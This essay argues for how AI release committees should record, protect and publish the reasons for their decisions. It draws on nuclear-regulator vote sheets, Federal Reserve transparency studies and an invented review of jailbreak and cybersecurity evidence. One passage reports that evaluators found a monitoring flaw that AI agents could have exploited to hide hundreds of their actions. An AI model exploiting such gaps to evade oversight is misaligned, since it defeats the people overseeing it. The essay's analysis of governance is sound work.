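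The record should also show who had the authority to accept the risk. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022), someone with formally delegated safety responsibilities authorises a safety case report after managers at the appropriate level have reviewed every risk. Where a group advises and an executive decides, as at OpenAI, the record needs an entry from each.

The record then identifies the model version, including its safeguards and the tools it can use. Developers keep changing models after release, so a decision about one version may not apply to the next. The EU code lists further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use as changes that may require a new report.

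The standard should go into the record before the members see the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The evidence entry should name the few results that carried the most weight, because a 300-page attachment doesn't show which ones the members relied on. The EU code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops the developer from picking flattering examples, and readers can use the samples to check whether the summary interprets the score correctly.

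The strongest evidence against the decision should have its own entry, preferably written by someone who opposes release or has agreed to argue against it. The members then have to respond to the best objection rather than the easiest one. If the model later causes harm, the entry will also show investigators whether the members knew of the warning signs.

Each member then gives a reason and adds any dissent. A condition should name a person, a task and a date, since nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise to "continue monitoring".

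The last entry lists the findings that would reopen the decision and names who is watching for them. The EU code's examples include serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. When developers update a report, they add a log of what changed and why, with a version number and a date. A decision record needs the same kind of log, so that members can't quietly replace their original reasons with better ones.

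### A record for Ada, Bram and Cleo

The three reviewers who voted 3–0 for release on three different grounds could have written the following record. The figures are invented.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | May the company offer Model M to all paying customers from March 9? |
| Version | Build 12, with web search and classifier version 5. The company keeps the weights private. Any other build needs a new decision. |
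| Standard | Release if (A) M is below the cybersecurity threshold, (B) the safeguards would suffice even if it were above, or (C) equally capable models are already public. M is above the threshold if it breaks into at least 5 of our 20 hardened test systems. |
| Evidence relied on | M broke into 3 systems. Of 400 jailbreaks, 2 passed every safeguard, and neither worked after staff retrained the classifier. Two rivals report that their public models broke into 3 and 4 of the same systems. |
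| Strongest evidence against | With twice the time, M broke into 6 systems. Nobody has tried new jailbreaks on the retrained classifier. Nobody here has checked the rivals' figures. |
| Ada's ground | A. The normal time limit reflects how people will use M. I reject B because the classifier has faced only old attacks, and C because the figures are unchecked. |
| Bram's ground | B. Both successful jailbreaks used one trick, which the classifier now blocks. I reject A because attackers will take the extra time, and C because the figures are unchecked. |
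| Cleo's ground | C. Attackers can get the same help elsewhere. I reject A because of the longer test, and B because the classifier has faced only old attacks. |
| Vote and dissents | 3–0 for release. Nobody dissents from the outcome. Two members dissent from each ground. |
| Conditions | By April 9, the head of security tests both rival models on the 20 systems and has outsiders try 400 new jailbreaks on M. |
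| Findings that reopen the decision | Ada: M breaks into 5 systems within the normal time limit. Bram: a new jailbreak passes every safeguard. Cleo: the rival models do worse than M. If one ground fails, we meet within two days. If two fail, the company suspends access until we vote again. |
| Dates | We wrote our grounds separately on March 2, met and voted on March 4, and confirmed our grounds the same day. |

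If this record had been on file, staff would have called a meeting as soon as the later test undermined Ada's reason, and the company would have suspended access when Cleo's reason failed too.

Most of the objections that committee members raise to each other's reasons come from the entry on contrary evidence. If that entry troubles nobody on the committee, its author probably hasn't found the strongest contrary evidence.

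### The nuclear regulator's vote sheets

NRC commissioners have published individual reasons for decades, and the agency's online index, *Commission Voting Records (CVR)*, goes back to 1997. Under the NRC's *Voting* (2016), each commissioner ticks "Approved", "Disapproved", "Abstain" or "Not Participating" on a short form and may add comments. Colleagues receive each completed form by email. The Commission's secretary then writes a memorandum stating what a majority supports, and normally releases it with the forms.

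The sheets can record disagreement that a memorandum leaves out, as they did for a decision on how the NRC inspects working reactors. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) told the staff in January 2026 that the Commission had approved five proposals, but it gives no votes or reasons. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners had ticked both "Approved" and "Disapproved" because they accepted some proposals and rejected others.

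One disputed proposal concerned "White" findings, the second-lowest of four grades of safety problem. The staff wanted to stop adding up a plant's White findings to decide whether it needed closer supervision. Crowell disapproved in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*. No plant had collected enough White findings to trigger closer supervision since 2015, and he thought this might mean that the existing rule worked. Marzano called a decision premature in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, because another proposal in the package might reduce the number of White findings and make the old threshold about right. Staff drafting the next proposal would want to know that Marzano's objection could disappear once the NRC finishes its wider reforms, but Crowell's probably would not.

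The commissioners also disagreed about simplifying the labels that inspectors use for the human and organisational causes of problems. Wright (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, and Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, both complained that the labelling programme was too subjective. Wright voted against the change and asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate safety culture. Nieh voted for it and warned against giving the staff that task. The memorandum does not show that they voted differently despite sharing this complaint.

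A reader can also use the sheets to trace where the instructions came from. Crowell lost on both disputed proposals, but he had asked that the staff justify any cut in inspections with data, and the memorandum repeats his request almost word for word. So a member who expects to lose a vote still has a reason to write a careful comment.

The form has gaps that a release review should fill. Comments are optional, even on a hard decision. Weaver (2026), in *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, ticked "Approved" and, under comments, "None", which is harmless for a routine report. The form also has no space for contrary evidence or for findings that would change a member's vote. Any commissioner can ask the Commission in writing to reconsider a decision, but the decision stays in force meanwhile unless a majority suspends it. That default is reasonable for inspection rules but riskier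 for a model that thousands of people are already using, so the sample record suspends access automatically when two grounds fail.

### One statement or several, with or without names

A collective statement gives staff a single text to follow, and drafting it can expose disagreements that the members hadn't noticed. But members may be tempted to bargain over the wording until it is vague enough for everyone to sign. Individual statements are more accurate and need no bargaining, but they can conflict and leave staff unsure what to do.

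The NRC has both a collective text and individual votes, but its procedures tell staff not to act on the individual votes, so only the collective text has authority. A release committee could copy this with a joint statement of the outcome, the conditions and any reasons a majority shares, followed by each member's own reasons. It should keep the individual reasons even when everyone agrees on the outcome. In June 2026, the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) on supplies of potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid from radiation, showed five approvals and five sets of comments.

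If the record names the member who gave each reason, later readers can ask members what they meant and compare their reasoning from one release to the next. A reviewer who demanded independent replication in March but stopped asking for it before a big launch in June would have to explain the change, which readers could not see in a record without names.

Naming members also exposes them to pressure. E&E News' *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing* reports that Commissioner Marzano told senators it was a "possibility" that he could be fired if the NRC refused to license an unsafe reactor, and that Commissioner Crowell said he could be fired on any given day. The White House had already removed another commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term expired. A company employee who votes against a profitable launch may have even less protection.

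The body can keep names in the original record and replace them with letters in the copies it circulates, while its secretary holds the key. On a committee of three this gives members little anonymity, since anyone who knows that Bram builds safeguards will guess who wrote about them. But it keeps a member's reasons linked over the years. It does not settle what outsiders may see, which can also affect how candidly members write.

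### Writing before the vote

Experiments on judges suggest that reasons help more when people write them before deciding. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran three studies with serving judges in China. In the first, Liu gave some judges a stimulus meant to make them dislike a defendant. Some judges had to write their reasons before deciding, and others decided straight away. The stimulus affected those who wrote first significantly less.

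In the second study, a compulsory period of deliberation reduced bias in much the same way. Part of the benefit may therefore come from slowing down. A committee that wants to avoid paperwork could get some of it by waiting a day between discussion and vote. The third study simulated judges who leave the writing to their clerks, and delegation made the biases stronger.

"Significantly" here means statistically significant, and such an effect can still be small. The setting also differs from a release review. Disliking a defendant is a different bias from wanting one's employer to succeed, and a judge deciding alone has no colleagues to correct them. Judges in China also tend to write as little as possible, according to China Justice Observer's *Chinese judges learning how to write reasons for judgment*, so a duty to write may change their habits more than those of engineers who write reports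 every week. The studies support writing the reasons first, but they don't show how much bias this would remove at a company.

The result on delegation should worry companies in particular, because it is natural for a committee to vote and then ask staff to draft the explanation, and an AI company can also ask its own model. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen that already works this way. The judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises the text. The case study did not test for bias, but the workflow it describes combines delegated writing with reasons that come after the decision. Members should write their own grounds, though they can safely let staff or a model check figures and correct grammar.

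*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research showing that having to justify a judgment can reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, cares how they reached their view and hasn't revealed its own opinion. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

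Reviewers inside a company usually know that the leadership wants to launch. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A committee whose record goes only to the chief executive risks the same behaviour. Its members would do better if they knew before opening the test reports that an outside reader with no stake in the launch would question them about their reasoning.

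A member who writes down "release" early may spend the discussion defending it. The committee can reduce this risk by first asking each member for a private note on the evidence and their doubts, without a vote. Members then write provisional grounds, discuss them, and confirm or change them when they vote. The committee should keep the earlier versions on file so that readers can see which arguments changed members' minds.

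### Judging the process or the result

People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). Lerner and Tetlock found that process accountability more often leads people to weigh evidence evenly. People who expect others to judge them by results can become anxious to prove an earlier choice right and put more money into a failing project.

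Release reviews have another reason to favour process, because disasters are rare. Suppose each release carries a 1% chance of a serious incident under a careless committee and a 0.1% chance under a careful one. The careless committee would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without an incident, compared with 99% for the careful committee. After ten incident-free releases, an observer who began with even odds would be only about 52% sure that a committee was the careful one, and would learn far more from its decision records.

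But people can follow every step of a process without thinking. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research emphasising the benefits of process accountability and points out blind spots in it. Members can add some accountability for results by recording predictions they can check soon, such as how many working jailbreaks outsiders will find in the first month. If their predictions keep failing, they can learn from that without waiting for a catastrophe.

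### Three objections to written reasons

There is evidence that written reasons are often rationalisations, as sceptics say. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most say that precedent matters little to them. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly, although the judges rarely mentioned it in their reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, showed that judges under improper influence may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

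A decision record can help even though it can't prove that its authors were sincere. This is partly because writing down reasons before deciding seems to change some decisions, and because other people can check a stated reason whatever the motive behind it. If Bram secretly wants his bonus but writes that no jailbreak gets past the classifier, a single working jailbreak disproves his stated reason.

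Readers can often detect rationalisation from the dates in the record. A stated reason may cite a test that staff finished after the vote, or the standard may first appear in a draft written after the results were known. A file is also suspicious if every piece of evidence favours release and every member's wording matches the press announcement.

Another objection is that reasons turn into boilerplate as busy people learn which phrases satisfy the form. A reader can test for this by deleting the model's name and asking a colleague which release the record describes. If the record would fit any of the last five releases, it is boilerplate. Other signs are years without a dissent and the same list, for every model, of findings that would reopen the decision.

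A stricter form may not help, because members may then record only what is easy to defend. In Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing leaned more towards formal rules and less towards equity, according to the summary on Bar-Ilan University's *judicial decision making* page. A release reviewer might likewise cite a threshold score and leave out the unease she felt after a week of working with the model. The form should let her record a worry about the model's behaviour in long tasks, even if she can't yet tie it to a threshold.

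Company lawyers will object that a record creates evidence for a future lawsuit. In American courts the other side can usually demand internal documents, and a written dissent from a reviewer who predicted the harm would damage the company's defense. A jury may also judge a company more harshly if it wrote down a risk and went ahead than if it never considered the risk.

Keeping no record removes less of this danger than it seems to, because the other side can still demand the test reports, emails and chat messages. Without a record, the company also has to explain its decision after the fact, and courts often distrust such explanations. In Europe, a developer that signed the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must give the AI Office a written justification anyway. Most of the added legal risk of a record comes from members' individual reasons and dissents. A company that leaves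 them out denies its opponents one piece of evidence, but it also loses its best proof that it heard and answered the objections. It can keep legal advice in a separate document so that lawyers don't have to edit the members' reasons.

Files written in fear of litigation tend to have gaps. The minutes may note that members "discussed the matter orally", every page may be marked as legally privileged, or the decision record may omit an alarming result from a staff report.

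## How the prospect of publication changes deliberation

Reviewers may also hold back if they expect outsiders to read what they said. An engineer with a half-formed worry about a model might mention it to colleagues in private, but not if a journalist could later quote her, and the committee would then decide without hearing it. A company can use this argument against publishing anything beyond the outcome of a release review. American government agencies use a version of it when they withhold internal advice under the deliberative-process exemption to freedom-of-information law.

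Alan Greenspan made the same argument to Congress in 1993, when he was chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. He said that his rate-setting committee could not work effectively if members worried that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public. He expected the public record to turn into bland pronouncements. The Fed went on to publish records of the meetings, as Congress wanted, and economists have since been able to test his prediction.

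### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks meet eight times a year, and 12 of these 19 people vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the taping but believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. Staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing up the discussions, and they kept the typescripts.

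Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they expected publication.

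*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) made this comparison for 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after Meade and Stasavage allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

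The votes were a useful check because the Fed had published them both before and after 1993. The new policy should not have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage found that it didn't. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

That habit had been common. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted how often members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed rate over the same nine years. Voting members did so 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. So more than a third of the voters who spoke against his rate must have voted for his proposal anyway. Meade suggests that some thought their disagreement too small to justify a formal dissent, and that others wanted to support a chairman who had to defend the decision before Congress.

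These are corrected figures. The original article gave 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, and Meade revised them after two other economists noticed an error. Her correction applies only to that article. Her work with Stasavage covers the same years and may share some data, so the direction of its findings is safer to rely on than their exact size.

### More preparation and less argument

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied everything members said about monetary policy, including remarks that expressed no disagreement. They separately analysed the economic discussion, in which members report on the economy after weeks of preparation, and the policy discussion, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal, mostly on the spot. The researchers used software to count the words, questions and numbers in the remarks, and sorted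 the remarks by topic with an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together.

A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the economy also changed during those years. Fed staff had also begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with peers who had 20 more years of experience in the Fed. Newcomers are still building their reputations, so the prospect of publication should affect them more. The table shows both comparisons, as percentages of the average before November 1993.

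| | Economic discussion: all members | Economic discussion: newcomers relative to veterans | Policy discussion: all members | Policy discussion: newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | no clear difference | +30% | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | no clear change | no clear difference | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | no clear change | no clear difference | −29% | −52% |
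| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers cited more data and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues call this the discipline effect, meaning that people prepare better when outsiders will judge their work. In the policy discussion, newcomers spoke up less often and kept closer to their colleagues' topics. They also became about 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, which is evidence of conformity.

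The last of these results is the weakest, because it relies on a probability of dissent that the software estimated from each member's choice of topics. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Meade and Stasavage measured the change across all members, so this doesn't refute their finding.

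To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by how closely a member's topics matched what colleagues talked about later. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

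This measure can overstate influence, because a newcomer who sticks to subjects that already interest the chairman will also seem to predict what he says next. A second version partly avoids this problem by comparing members' remarks in the economic discussion, where newcomers had become more distinctive, with the policy discussion later in the same meeting. On that version, newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 2% to 7%. Hansen and colleagues don't claim that interest rate decisions improved as a result.

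Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate whether decisions improved. They built a mathematical model of what each member knows, prefers and hopes to gain in reputation, and fitted it to FOMC discussions from 1970 to 2008. They found that publicity reduced dissent on average but raised the overall chance that a member recommended the right policy, although it did harm in booms while helping in recessions. Their main explanation is that members with a leaning, such as a habitual preference for low rates, suppress it in public because they want to look competent and unbiased, which would mean that some of the disagreement that disappeared after 1993 came from bias.

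Nobody can directly observe which interest rate was right, so these estimates depend heavily on the model. The two teams also disagree about who conformed. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out the governors, whereas Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that conformity rose among governors and fell among regional presidents. Greenspan was probably right that the meetings would become stiffer, but there is little evidence that the decisions became worse.

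### Why experts hide disagreement

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) offers a theory of why members behave this way. Members of its hypothetical committee want to make a good decision, but they also want the public to think they are well informed. They share what they know with each other and then vote. Visser and Swank show that such a committee presents a united front.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose two reviewers, Ada and Bram, each have an even chance of being an expert. An expert always answers a yes-or-no question about a model correctly, and anyone else guesses at random. An outsider doesn't know the right answer and can see only whether the two agree. If they agree, the chance that Ada is an expert rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and her chance falls to 33%. Bram's chances change in the same way, so disagreement damages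 both reputations, including that of the reviewer who was right.

Ada and Bram can avoid this damage by arguing in private and then announcing a joint decision. If they expect the argument to become public, they can protect their reputations only by not arguing, and the committee loses whatever it would have learned from the argument.

Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes an unconventional decision more attractive. This is probably because such a decision makes a committee look well informed, since outsiders expect its members to depart from the usual course only when they have strong evidence and agree about it. At a company that releases nearly every model it tests, the unconventional decision is to refuse, so concern for their public reputation could make reviewers more cautious, although this kind of theory gives no estimate of how much.

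Members who must publish their discussions can also hold the real discussion somewhere else. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) predict that such committees will meet before the official meeting, and present evidence that the FOMC responded this way. The fall in voiced dissent might then mean only that members had moved their disagreements to these earlier meetings.

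Hansen and colleagues doubt that private talks before meetings explain their findings. The FOMC tries to follow the spirit of a federal law against unannounced meetings. The results also became stronger when the researchers excluded the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan and could most easily talk to him beforehand. But colleagues at an AI company share an office and a chat system, so they could meet privately more easily than a bank president in St. Louis.

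Laboratory experiments avoid some of these complications because the experimenter decides who sees what. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, gave committee members private information of varying accuracy and let them deliberate and vote. Members had a reason to appear accurate to an outside observer. The observer saw only the committee's decision under secrecy, also saw individual votes at the middle level of transparency, and saw the deliberation as well at the highest level.

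Transparency made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in the deliberation and in the vote. An earlier version of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports that error rates under transparency and secrecy differed sharply, even though participants revealed more under transparency than the theory predicted. The experiment is good evidence that concern for reputation can cause this harm, but weaker evidence about the total effect of publicity, because participants received their information from the experimenter. Real committee members can spend weeks gathering more, and Hansen and colleagues found the benefit of transparency in that preparation.

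### Publishing the discussion or the reasons

None of this research supports outcome-only publication. The Fed already published members' votes before 1993. Since 1936 it had also published a short account of every meeting, without saying who had made which argument. The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which the public could eventually read every word. A company that cites their work to defend announcing only the outcome is asking for more secrecy than the Fed had when Greenspan spoke to Congress.

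The reasons for a decision are what members still believe at the end of a discussion, after the guesses, bad ideas and questions that people are embarrassed to ask. If a committee publishes only its reasons, Bram can ask whether the classifier might fail in Welsh, learn that staff have tested it in Welsh, and never see his question in print. He also knows that he will have to defend his final reasons in public, which should encourage him to prepare.

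Publishing reasons can still make members less candid. The FOMC's official votes were always public and showed less disagreement than its private discussion. Ada might likewise play down a doubt when writing a reason she expects to publish under her name, but her colleagues would at least have heard it before they voted.

The Bank of England faced this choice in 2014. A parliamentary committee had asked it to consider keeping full transcripts of meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, and releasing them after some years. At the time, staff recorded the meetings but erased the recordings once the official minutes were published, according to the Bank's *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings*. The Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, for advice.

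The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee met over two days. Members debated freely on the first day and mostly read out prepared statements of their positions on the second. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) advised the Bank to publish transcripts of the second day only. He drew on research by the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, according to LSE, the London university where she works. The policy took effect in March 2015. The Bank chose to delay publication by eight years, so the first transcripts were due in March 2023, The Independent reported.

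As part of the same reforms, the Bank began to publish its minutes on the day of the decision instead of two weeks later. The public would now get a summary of the arguments that day and the members' prepared statements after eight years, but no transcript of the first day's free debate. According to *BoE reduces MPC rate meetings in procedure shake-up* (Jones, 2014), Warsh had four aims: sound decisions, clear communication, accountability and an accurate historical record. His plan gives up part of the last aim, since historians will not have a transcript of that debate.

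Hansen and colleagues approve of this division. Members have done their thinking before the second day, so publishing what they say that day can't stifle much debate, and knowing it will be published should make them prepare better arguments. This is an inference from the Fed's experience, and the Bank's own reform still needs to be tested.

A release committee could divide its work in a similar way. The members' provisional grounds and discussion would correspond to the first day, and their final grounds to the second. If the committee keeps the provisional grounds on file, it should protect them as it protects the discussion. Members who expected their first drafts to be published would polish those too, and the drafts would no longer show how anyone's mind had changed.

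### What carries over to AI companies

Outsiders can't repeat these studies on AI release reviews because companies don't publish the transcripts. The theory probably applies to AI reviewers, who are also experts with ambiguous evidence and reputations to protect. It may even apply more strongly, because people rarely find out whether a release decision was right. If a company withholds a model, nobody learns what harm it would have done. In *Committees As Active Audiences*, Swank and Visser (2018) study committees for which the truth stays hidden even after the decision. Members' reputations, including among their own colleagues, then have to rest on something other than results.

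The biggest difference from the Fed is that many reviewers of AI releases are employees. A full term for a Fed governor is 14 years, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group for one year. Even if a discussion is kept from the public, the executive whose opinion matters most to a reviewer's career may be in the room or may read the minutes the next day.

Even at the Fed, some members held back in private. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately. His remark appeared in a book in 1987, when members still believed that their discussions were secret. Secrecy will do little to make a reviewer more candid if she mainly fears her boss. Publishing her reasons might help, because a future employer could respect a careful dissent, but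 it might also make the company angrier with her. The Fed studies can't show which effect would be larger.

The members of Visser and Swank's imaginary committee care about the decision and their reputations. Reviewers may have a third motive if they own shares in the company. A reviewer with shares might hide a disagreement because news of it could lower the share price, even if she didn't mind looking foolish. But if Iaryczower and colleagues are right that people suppress their biases in public, publishing her reasons could make her more careful about favouring a launch. This would work only if readers knew about her shares, so a company that publishes reviewers' reasons should also publish whether those reviewers have a financial interest in the release.

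Staying silent is riskier when there is a launch date. The FOMC meets again within weeks and can reverse a decision. Hansen and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who often used his remarks at one meeting to prepare colleagues for the next. A release reviewer who saves her doubt for the next meeting may find that thousands of customers are already using the model, or that the company has published the weights and can't take them back. The deadline also weakens the argument that publicity disciplines reviewers, because a reviewer who receives the test report two days before the vote has no time to gather more evidence, even if she wants to look well prepared.

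This makes it more important to protect the discussion itself. Whatever it publishes, a release committee can help protect its discussion by asking its most senior member to speak last. Greenspan opened the policy discussion with his own proposal, which gave everyone else a position to conform to.

The central banks' delays would need to be shorter for reviews of AI releases. A transcript published in autumn 2026 after an eight-year delay would date from before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model, and would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust Astra. A six-month delay would be more useful to readers, but the reviewers would still be in the same jobs and might be more guarded. The Fed studies examined only a five-year delay, so they don't show how much more guarded the reviewers would be.

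## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

A committee that has kept a good record still has to decide who may read which parts of it. Privacy helps members speak candidly, which is a reason to protect their discussion but a much weaker reason to hide their conclusions. Companies have four other arguments for secrecy: some details would help people do harm, some would weaken the company's own security, some are trade secrets, and some could hurt the company in court. Each is a legitimate reason to withhold parts of a record, but a company can also use an objection to publishing one paragraph of evidence as an excuse for not explaining the decision at all.

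### What each argument for secrecy covers

In the sample record, Bram wrote that both successful jailbreaks used one trick, which the classifier now blocks. The trick itself could help an attacker, so the company should keep it secret. Bram's sentence is harmless because a reader would still have to discover the trick. A practical test is whether reading a sentence would let a capable attacker do anything he couldn't do before. Most test scores and nearly all reasons are safe to publish by this standard. A few reasons aren't, such as "We accept the weaker filter in Portuguese because few customers use it," which would show attackers which language to try. Occasionally even an outcome is unsafe to publish. If a company announced that it had refused to release a model because the model could design a new pathogen, other people would learn that this was possible.

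Security can justify withholding more of the reasons, but usually only for a while. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions. In July, a detailed public explanation that relied on this monitoring could have helped someone defeat it. The evaluators described the flaw publicly on October 22. By then, OpenAI had told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had not verified the patches. A company that redacts reasons for security should say what would end the redaction, such as a verified patch.

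A committee's reasons rarely depend on trade secrets such as training methods, data sources and customer lists, and a rival gains little from reading "We required that no known attack get past all the layers." If a company's tests were expensive to build, that is a good reason to hide the test questions, which it should hide anyway so that nobody trains a model on them, but not to hide the pass mark. A competitor might set its own standard just below the published one, but customers and regulators could then compare the two.

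A company can also keep an outcome secret for commercial reasons if it refuses to release a model that it never announced. Outsiders see the releases but may never hear of a refusal, so they can't tell whether a committee that approved ten models refused two others or none. The company could publish the number of refusals once a year without describing the products.

The risk of litigation is the argument most likely to keep reasons, especially dissents, out of public view. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should publish as little as possible, so that nobody can quote it in a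 complaint.

But the lawsuit shows the legal risk of broad assurances. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. A company that published a test result with its known weakness would be harder to accuse of deception. Bonta's office also objects to secrecy. Its complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of messages. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has tested the allegations.

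| Argument for secrecy | Outcome | Reasons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | Almost never covered | Rarely covered | Working attacks, biological methods |
| Security | Almost never covered | Covered until the company fixes a weakness that the reason reveals | Monitoring rules, unpatched flaws |
| Trade secrets | Covered only if the model is unannounced | Rarely covered | Training methods, data, test questions |
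| Litigation | Not covered | Legal advice only | Rarely covered, since opponents can usually demand it |

### From a bare announcement to the full record

Ada, Bram and Cleo voted 3–0 to release Model M, each on a different ground. Under outcome-only publication, their company would announce:

> From March 9, Model M will be available to all paying customers.

This takes no effort and commits the company to nothing. If the committee also publishes its vote and its standard, readers learn that a committee exists and what standard it applied, and they can check whether it applies the same one to the next model. None of the four arguments for secrecy is a strong reason to withhold the vote or the standard. But in this case, a 3–0 vote published without reasons would mislead people, because it hides how little the members agreed on.

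The committee could correct that impression with short reasons:

> Our release committee voted 3–0 to offer Model M to all paying customers from March 9. One member found that M is below our cybersecurity threshold. Another found that our safeguards would suffice even if M were above the threshold. The third found that equally capable models are already public. Each member rejected the other two grounds. If two grounds fail, we will suspend access until the committee votes again.

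A press office would want to delete the sentence about the rejected grounds, but without it the statement reads as if the committee had three good reasons. Readers still can't judge whether any member was right, because the statement contains no evidence. For that they need redacted reasons:

> M broke into 3 of our 20 hardened test systems within the normal time limit. Our threshold is 5. With twice the time, M broke into 6. Of 400 jailbreaks, 2 passed every safeguard, both by the same method [REDACTED: description of the method, which could help attackers]. Neither worked after we retrained the classifier, but nobody has tried new jailbreaks since. Two rivals report that their public models broke into 3 and 4 of the same systems. We have not checked their figures. Member 1 relies on the threshold, because the normal time limit reflects how people will use M. Member 2 relies on the safeguards,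 because the retrained classifier blocks the method. Member 3 relies on the rival models, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each member rejects the other two members' arguments.

A security researcher who read this on March 9 could object that attackers won't respect the time limit. Another could offer to try new jailbreaks, and a rival could correct its own figures. The company had to remove only one description to make this possible, although a real record would need more redactions than this invented one. If the company also removed all the numbers, readers would again have to take the members' reasons on trust.

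Delayed publication works best for material that will become harmless. A company can release the details of an attack once it has patched the flaw, or the whole record once it has retired the model. It should set a latest date for publication, because otherwise it may never declare the patch complete. Delay works poorly for the main reasons for a release decision, because customers decide in a model's first weeks whether to use it.

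Sealed reasons are fuller than any redacted version, but very few people read them. Full publication, with all the evidence and the members' names, is realistic for a model with modest abilities or one that nobody uses any more, but for a model like Astra it would mean publishing working attacks.

A company can combine these options. It could give an outside reader the complete record before the vote, publish short reasons on the day of release, and add a redacted record a few weeks later.

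### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. Developers can include all this in a system card.

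When a large developer in California releases a model, it must publish the outcome and a summary of the evidence, but it doesn't have to explain why the evidence justified release. Its framework must describe its general procedure for reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. It does have to justify any material change to the framework, and it must publish the justification and the new version within 30 days.

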